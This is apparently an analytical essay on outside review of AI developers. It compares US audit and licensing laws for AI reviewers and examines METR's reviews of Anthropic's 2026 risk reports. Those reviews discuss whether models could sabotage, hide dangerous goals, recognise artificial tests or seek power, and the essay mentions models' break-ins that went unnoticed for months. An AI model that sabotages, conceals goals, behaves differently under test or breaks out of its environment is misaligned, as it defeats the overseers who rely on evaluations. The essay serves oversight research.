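American lawmakers have mostly left AI reviews to private organisations. The table compares their laws and a federal bill, which is pending before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

| | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | How the law defines independence | Who checks the reviewer | Is a review compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
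| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | No licensing body | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer; the state designates IVOs | Developer, at market rates | No dependence on the assessed company or control by it | Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | State approves up to five IVOs | Kalkar and colleagues name no payer | Kalkar and colleagues give no definition | Department of Consumer Protection | No |
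| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Very large developer, from licensed IVOs | Probably the developer, which hires the IVO | Independent of the AI industry | Commerce Department | Yes, at least every six months |

Of the three states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer there may not make an auditor's pay depend on the result. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy could audit a developer that also buys other services from it. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier AI safety, but doesn't need a licence.

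The state will also see less than the auditor does, because the developer publishes a redacted audit report and sends the state the same version. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer has to keep the full report, but no state body has an explicit right to it. If an auditor missed a serious fault, officials might not be able to tell from the redacted copy.

Skipping the audit would be fairly cheap. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest kind of AI audit costs up to $600,000. A developer with something to hide might therefore prefer the fine, if it could tolerate the publicity.

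California instead gives reviewers a status they can advertise. By 2028 the state must set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report, but nobody has to hire one. AB 1405, which CIO Dive reports the governor signed on the same day as SB 813, adds a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, auditors may not accept or negotiate a job with a company while they are auditing it. If that is the only limit on such jobs, an auditor who hopes for one can pursue it as soon as the audit ends.

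In Connecticut's voluntary pilot, the state sets the standards that independent verification organizations (IVOs) apply. There are so few IVOs that the state could realistically inspect the work of every one, but each would also be hard to replace.

On paper, the FRONTIER Act would apply the strictest test of independence, because an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, whereas Illinois requires independence only from the company under audit. The bill leaves the details to regulations, which would have to address conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their sources of funding. It's hard to see how an organisation paid by AI developers could be fully independent of their industry, so the regulations would probably have to accept a weaker standard.

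The bill would create two reviews. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports it, explains that an auditor would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, while an IVO would check whether the framework is good enough. A developer could pass the audit by promising little in its framework. IVO reviews would be compulsory only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

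### What licensing can fix

The main advantage of a licence is that it gives a reviewer something to lose that no single developer controls. The auditor described earlier lowered its threshold from 90% to 30% because every refusal cost it 6 in fees. If its licence is worth 50 and a false acceptance brings a 20% chance of losing it, its threshold rises to 65%. If the chance is 2%, the threshold rises only to 36%.

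A licensing law can also set terms an evaluator would struggle to negotiate alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have a right to see unredacted records and would have to describe any important limit on its access. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the report before officials saw it. Commerce could also order another assessment to test an IVO's findings. Unlike Gujarat's random back-checks, these repeat assessments would be at officials' discretion, and the same IVO could apparently carry them out.

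Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, make a broader case for licensed reviewers. They point out that the public learned of break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic had missed its models' break-ins for months. A reviewer with a right to the records might have found them sooner, and would at least have made them harder to conceal. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs.

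Fathom also argues that competition would improve licensed IVOs and that the threat of losing a licence would keep them honest. But Chile's car inspectors became more lenient once they faced a competitor, even though the government decided who could inspect. Like a car owner, a developer that chooses and probably pays its IVO will have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

Licensing is also limited because, as Kalkar and colleagues note, there are still no established standards for judging whether an AI evaluator is competent or whether its methods work. They recommend that governments check what they can for now, such as technical expertise and record-keeping, and add requirements as the science improves. They also suggest giving evaluators test cases disguised as ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. For example, a government could plant a known fault in a model and see which evaluators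 report it.

### Pressure on the licensing office

A licensing scheme gives developers and reviewers a new set of officials to influence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first IVO that had room for a client. If the department was slow to issue that licence, developers could avoid reviews for longer. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for doing too little to establish the office that would run the scheme, and an understaffed office might cause such a delay unintentionally.

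The bill's licensing test is also demanding. Officials would have to find that every element of an IVO's plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed had acceptable precautions against catastrophe. With today's methods, perhaps nobody could honestly meet that test. If so, officials would have to either license nobody, which would suspend the scheme, or interpret the test generously.

Taking a licence away could be even harder. Suppose three IVOs each assess two of the six largest developers. If officials revoke one licence, two developers lose their reviewer, and the remaining IVOs may be too busy to take them on. Officials would also be admitting that they had licensed the wrong organisation. They would therefore have good reason to let a weak IVO continue. Once IVOs realised this, the 20% chance of losing a licence in the earlier example could fall towards 2%.

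Officials could instead make IVOs too cautious. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. None of the bill's listed grounds for revocation covers an IVO that raises too many false alarms. An IVO could therefore protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, which would make it harder for developers to tell which ones mattered. Credit-rating agencies gave more false warnings after the Dodd-Frank Act increased their liability. A developer's power to hire a different IVO would encourage IVOs to be more lenient, and nobody can yet predict which pressure would be stronger.

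Having several licensing bodies might not help. If states set different standards, an IVO could get its licence from the least demanding state and advertise it everywhere, much as developers shop for auditors. Ohio is considering a voluntary licence that would let IVOs choose which risks to assess, so two organisations with the same licence could do very different work.

An outside check on the licensing office would make these problems easier to see. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, report every year on how independent IVOs are from the industry and on barriers that keep new IVOs from competing. Keeping IVOs independent could conflict with attracting new ones, since the easiest way to attract more is to lower the requirements they must meet.

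Kalkar and colleagues want the licensing body to inspect a random sample of each IVO's work, along with its most consequential assessments and any that attract credible complaints. Licensing alone would still let developers choose their reviewers, but the common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would prevent this. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can already appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. If a government did the same for AI, developers could no longer reward a lenient reviewer with more work, but they would then try to influence the officials who appoint reviewers.

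## How developers' claims changed under outside review

No matter who appoints the reviewer, a review helps the public only if it changes what the developer claims or does, or shows readers which claims to distrust. The best evidence on this so far comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In two cases, METR reviewed both Anthropic's original text and a version revised in response to METR's criticism.

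### Two versions of a sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", the same words it had used about two older models in a pilot report that METR (2025) also reviewed.

METR received the Opus 4.6 report on February 11, asked about more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic replied with a revised report on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the revised version and lists the objections METR withdrew.

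| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's objection | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of sabotage is very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims are weak | Same claim, and METR agrees with it |
| Its training is unlikely to have given it dangerous goals | The argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, but other stages of training could also produce such goals | METR withdrew the objection |
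| Its limited abilities make serious, unnoticed harm very difficult | Anthropic hadn't specified which abilities sabotage would take | METR withdrew the objection, but still wanted more testable predictions |
| It is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests | It may recognise that the tests are artificial | METR kept the objection and was "uncertain" about the claim |

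METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, leaving six significant and nine minor. METR kept its two main disagreements. It still thought that the tests of the model's behaviour were weak evidence if the model could recognise a test, and that Anthropic had shown very little about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

A reviewer may withdraw an objection even if the argument hasn't improved. Two of the six minor objections were that Anthropic hadn't spelled out the reasoning behind a sentence. Anthropic could have answered them by adding the reasoning or by deleting the sentence, and METR's list doesn't show which it did. Deleting a weak sentence makes a report more accurate but adds no evidence that the model is safe.

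METR softened or dropped other objections because of what Anthropic told it in private. For example, METR had a significant objection about whether some of Anthropic's training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power, but reduced it to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results from its scans for such tasks. This made METR's verdict more favourable without making the public report more convincing. METR may well have been right, since it had better evidence than other readers, but those readers have to trust its judgement.

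Anthropic's openness could also make METR more wary. Anthropic admitted that one experiment had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at hiding suspicious side tasks than the published result implied. This disclosure left METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but only had METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about the model's training. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. A developer that wants to keep a veto during a pilot can make it less worrying by also letting the reviewer disclose that the review is under way.

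### The sixteenth employee

METR's next review produced a smaller but clearer correction. In the section of its February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and development (R&D), Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, because it couldn't replace even an entry-level AI researcher. The main evidence was the survey of 16 employees described earlier. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met its threshold.

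Three of the sixteen at first said the model was likely to meet the threshold within three months, and two said it already did. Anthropic then contacted all five. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. While working on the R&D section, METR learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because the original reply was clearly about something else.

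METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* suggests a more accurate summary, in which fifteen employees put the chance below 50% and one didn't directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear, so it withdrew one significant and one minor objection. The missing answer hardly changes the risk, but METR had itself repeated the error in March, so even a reviewer with private access can pass on a developer's mistake until it asks for the underlying answers.

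METR's other criticisms of the survey were more serious, and rewording the result couldn't fix them. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. All sixteen employees would have chosen it even if each had thought the chance was 45%. A reviewer who accepts only claims at least 90% likely to be true can't tell from such answers whether this claim qualifies. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

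Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level. One heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge employees towards answers that made the model seem less capable. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it contacted, but had received only summaries of those conversations.

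### Agreeing with a conclusion the evidence didn't support

METR said that the R&D section did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the original evidence. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

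A lack of public reports about a model is better evidence for some claims than for others. Suppose a reader initially sees a 10% chance that a model can automate a field of research. If it could, there would perhaps be a 90% chance that one of its many users would notice within a few months and tell people. After a few months without such reports, the 10% should fall to about 1%. But a model that commits sabotage would try to avoid attention. If there is only a 20% chance that anyone would notice, a lack of reports lowers an initial 10% to only about 8%. In its sabotage review, METR also gave some weight to the lack of incidents, but it deserves much less weight there than in a review of whether a model can automate research.

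Most of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6. METR published its sabotage review on March 12, weeks after the launch, and its review of the R&D section on May 8. A reviewer deciding before the launch would have had to rely on the argument that METR found inadequate.

METR grades a claim's reasoning separately from whether it agrees with the claim, so readers can see that Anthropic was probably right but hadn't shown it, though less careful ones will notice only that METR agreed. Developers also have less reason to fill the gaps in their arguments if they expect reviewers to do it for them. METR could discourage this by adding a grade for whether the developer's own evidence justified the launch at the time.

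### Softer claims in August

In its next risk report, a 186-page document released in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Some of the supporting claims also became more modest. In February, Anthropic had called Opus 4.6 "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding misaligned goals. The closest claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic also listed as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which had been METR's main disagreement in March.

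METR's criticism may have contributed to these changes, but the August report also covers newer models, including Mythos 5. A developer should become less certain as its models get better at hiding things, even if no outsider reads its reports.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers assessed the new claims about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They call the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions while Anthropic checked it.

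### Whether Anthropic's research was twice as fast

The August claims about automated research are a better test, because METR could compare Anthropic's public and private wording. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

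METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, there is a 44% chance that the true value is above two. Even if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably a little high, its public claim was optimistic, because the evidence did not support that much confidence.

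In its review of this section, published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published its eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. By then Anthropic's own statements had also changed. Its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

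| Date | Who made the claim | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | Research is significantly faster with AI, but not twice as fast |
| August | Anthropic, in private | Slightly less than twice as fast, possibly more |
| September | Anthropic | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Early November | Anthropic, to investors | May soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| November 5 | METR | Models are improving about twice as fast as in March 2024 to October 2025; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

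METR's result need not contradict Anthropic's August claim, because the two measure different things. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. METR compared the recent improvement of Anthropic's models with their improvement in an earlier period. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI provides 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. Progress with AI would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without it (2/1.2). METR's October finding is therefore compatible with a factor below two by Anthropic's measure.

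The threshold in Anthropic's current policy uses a measure closer to METR's. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets it when its models progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study and saw only its public version, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. Her conclusion depends partly on the baseline. METR notes that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% above METR's baseline, METR's factor of 2 would shrink to about 1.7.

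Anthropic and METR disagree more about how to describe the speed of research than about the speed itself. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's own team wasn't unanimous about its main estimate. News coverage left out some of this uncertainty. AP (2026) opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, although METR's estimate applied only to well-specified tasks.

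Anthropic had also changed its threshold between the two risk reports. In May, METR had objected that ruling out the full automation of research didn't rule out a dramatic acceleration with humans still in charge. The July policy measures acceleration directly. METR may have influenced this change, but older versions of the policy had already mentioned dramatic acceleration. Because the threshold changed, readers can't directly compare the February and August claims.

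### From "ruled out" to "cannot rule out"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model could seriously help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It could no longer clearly rule this out for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model could give such help. It therefore made the model's weights harder to steal and added filters to block a narrow range of dangerous requests. OpenAI made a similar decision about biological risks two months later, when it launched ChatGPT agent.

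In 2026, developers began making this kind of claim about other risks. In August, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Claims about automated research changed more slowly. In February, Anthropic was still ruling out that it had reached its threshold, largely on the basis of the staff survey. By November, it was telling investors that it might soon meet a new threshold. Developers may have been slower to change these claims partly because a company that admits its research is accelerating dramatically invites demands that it slow down, whereas filters for biology questions affect few customers.

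A developer that says "We cannot rule it out, so we added safeguards" may be showing real caution, but this claim can also be easier for a reviewer to accept. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. The claim that the model is harmless is then 70% likely to be true, so a reviewer who requires at least a 90% chance that a claim is true rejects it. Now suppose the developer adds safeguards that have an 80% chance of being sufficient if the model is dangerous. The claim that the model is safe to release with these safeguards is false only if the model is dangerous and the safeguards are insufficient, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. This claim is 94% likely to be true, so the reviewer accepts it.

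A developer can legitimately get a dangerous model accepted by relying on safeguards, provided they are as good as it thinks. If they have only a 50% chance of being good enough, the claim is 85% likely to be true, and the reviewer should refuse. A reviewer who sees a developer admit that its model may be dangerous may forget to be equally suspicious of its safeguards. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, had a gap that it had failed to notice for eleven months. It retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

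A developer can also save money by assuming that its model is dangerous, because it no longer needs the large trial that would settle the question. Reviewers rarely ask a company to prove that its model is dangerous. If a developer says that it can't rule out a danger for one model after another and never runs the trial, it may be saying so to avoid the trial. OpenAI, by contrast, kept investigating Astra until it had an answer.

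Some of these claims also advertise the product. An investor who reads that Anthropic may soon be improving its models dramatically faster could take this as both a warning and a reason to buy shares. The motive is hard to judge from the sentence alone. Anthropic may have wanted to be honest, to impress investors and to avoid lawsuits, which companies that sell shares can face for leaving out important risks.

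The sacrifices a developer makes because of its claim are better evidence of its motive. OpenAI's pause in training over Astra would have been an expensive way to advertise. A claim that requires no sacrifice could come from any of these motives. Even a large sacrifice doesn't prove caution, because the publicity could be worth more than the delay.

### Whether evaluation reports support their conclusions

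In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks how AI companies handle safety, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, after reading reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on their tests for dangerous abilities. Models often did well on these tests, especially in biology and hacking, but the companies concluded that the models weren't too dangerous, usually without explaining why the results showed this. He also thought the companies weren't drawing out their models' full abilities and published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

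His main criticism still applied to Anthropic's reports in early 2026. METR reached almost the same verdict on the R&D section. It also complained that Anthropic never specified how often or in what way Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave before the company suspected it of having dangerous goals. Without such a standard, almost any result short of a disaster can count as reassuring.

The reports had also become more explicit about their reasoning. METR thought Anthropic mostly presented its evidence clearly, and nearly all of METR's significant objections were to the reasoning. In 2025 a critic often had to guess how a company got from a test score to a conclusion, whereas METR could quote the sentence it disagreed with. The misalignment section of the August report goes further, with eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though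 that review is not independent.

A clearer argument can still fail to support its conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't used its power to request an outside review of the report. Conceding an objection still helps readers, who can adjust the conclusion themselves. But a developer that lists a serious weakness should say how much less confident it is as a result.

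### What would have changed anyway

METR may not be responsible for every improvement between the two drafts, because people revise drafts even when no outsider reads them. Anthropic's own stress-testing team also reviewed the sabotage report and may have suggested some of the changes. Nobody knows how many of the eight objections that METR withdrew would still have applied after another three weeks of purely internal work.

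Claims can change without a METR review. Anthropic raised its rating for chemical and biological weapons after it found the gap in its own classifiers, though METR didn't review those sections of the February report.

The developers studied here also volunteered for review. According to its *Updates*, METR published five reviews of developers' risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, all of them reviews of Anthropic's reports. It has piloted other kinds of risk assessment with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A company that invites criticism is probably more willing to act on it, so the same review might achieve less at a company forced to accept it. But it might achieve more if that company's first drafts were worse.

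A developer can also keep its weakest claims away from reviewers. METR's study of Anthropic's research was originally going to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, and METR could at least tell readers about the change. If Anthropic had dropped the idea before METR arrived, outsiders would not have known about it.

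To measure the effect of outside review, a researcher would need to compare reviewed claims with similar claims that had no outside review. Several developers could deposit the first drafts of their risk reports with a neutral body, which would choose half the drafts at random for outside review. The rest would get the usual internal review over the same number of weeks. Experts would then count the flaws in the first and final versions without knowing which drafts had been reviewed externally. METR shouldn't do the counting, because it has an interest in finding that its reviews work.

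The experiment would need quite a few reports. Suppose each first draft has 20 flaws, and developers fix 20% of them on their own and 35% after an outside review. If each fix were independent of the others, seven reports in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. But careful teams probably fix many more flaws than careless ones, so the experiment might need about twenty reports in each group. There aren't yet that many developers writing such reports.

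Randomly choosing sections for outside review would be more practical than choosing whole reports. Six developers that each published two four-section reports a year would provide 48 sections, half of which would go to an outside reviewer. This design would slightly underestimate the effect of review if a developer applied the reviewer's advice to its other sections too. Developers would also have to register their planned sections before the draw, so that they couldn't quietly drop the one they least wanted an outsider to read.

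Besides counting flaws, the researchers would have to check, a year or two later, which claims had turned out to be true, because a reviewer can get developers to write "low" instead of "very low" everywhere without making the claims more accurate. This is feasible for predictions about what a model can do, since thousands of users will test them, but much harder for claims about catastrophes, which may be false for years before anything happens.
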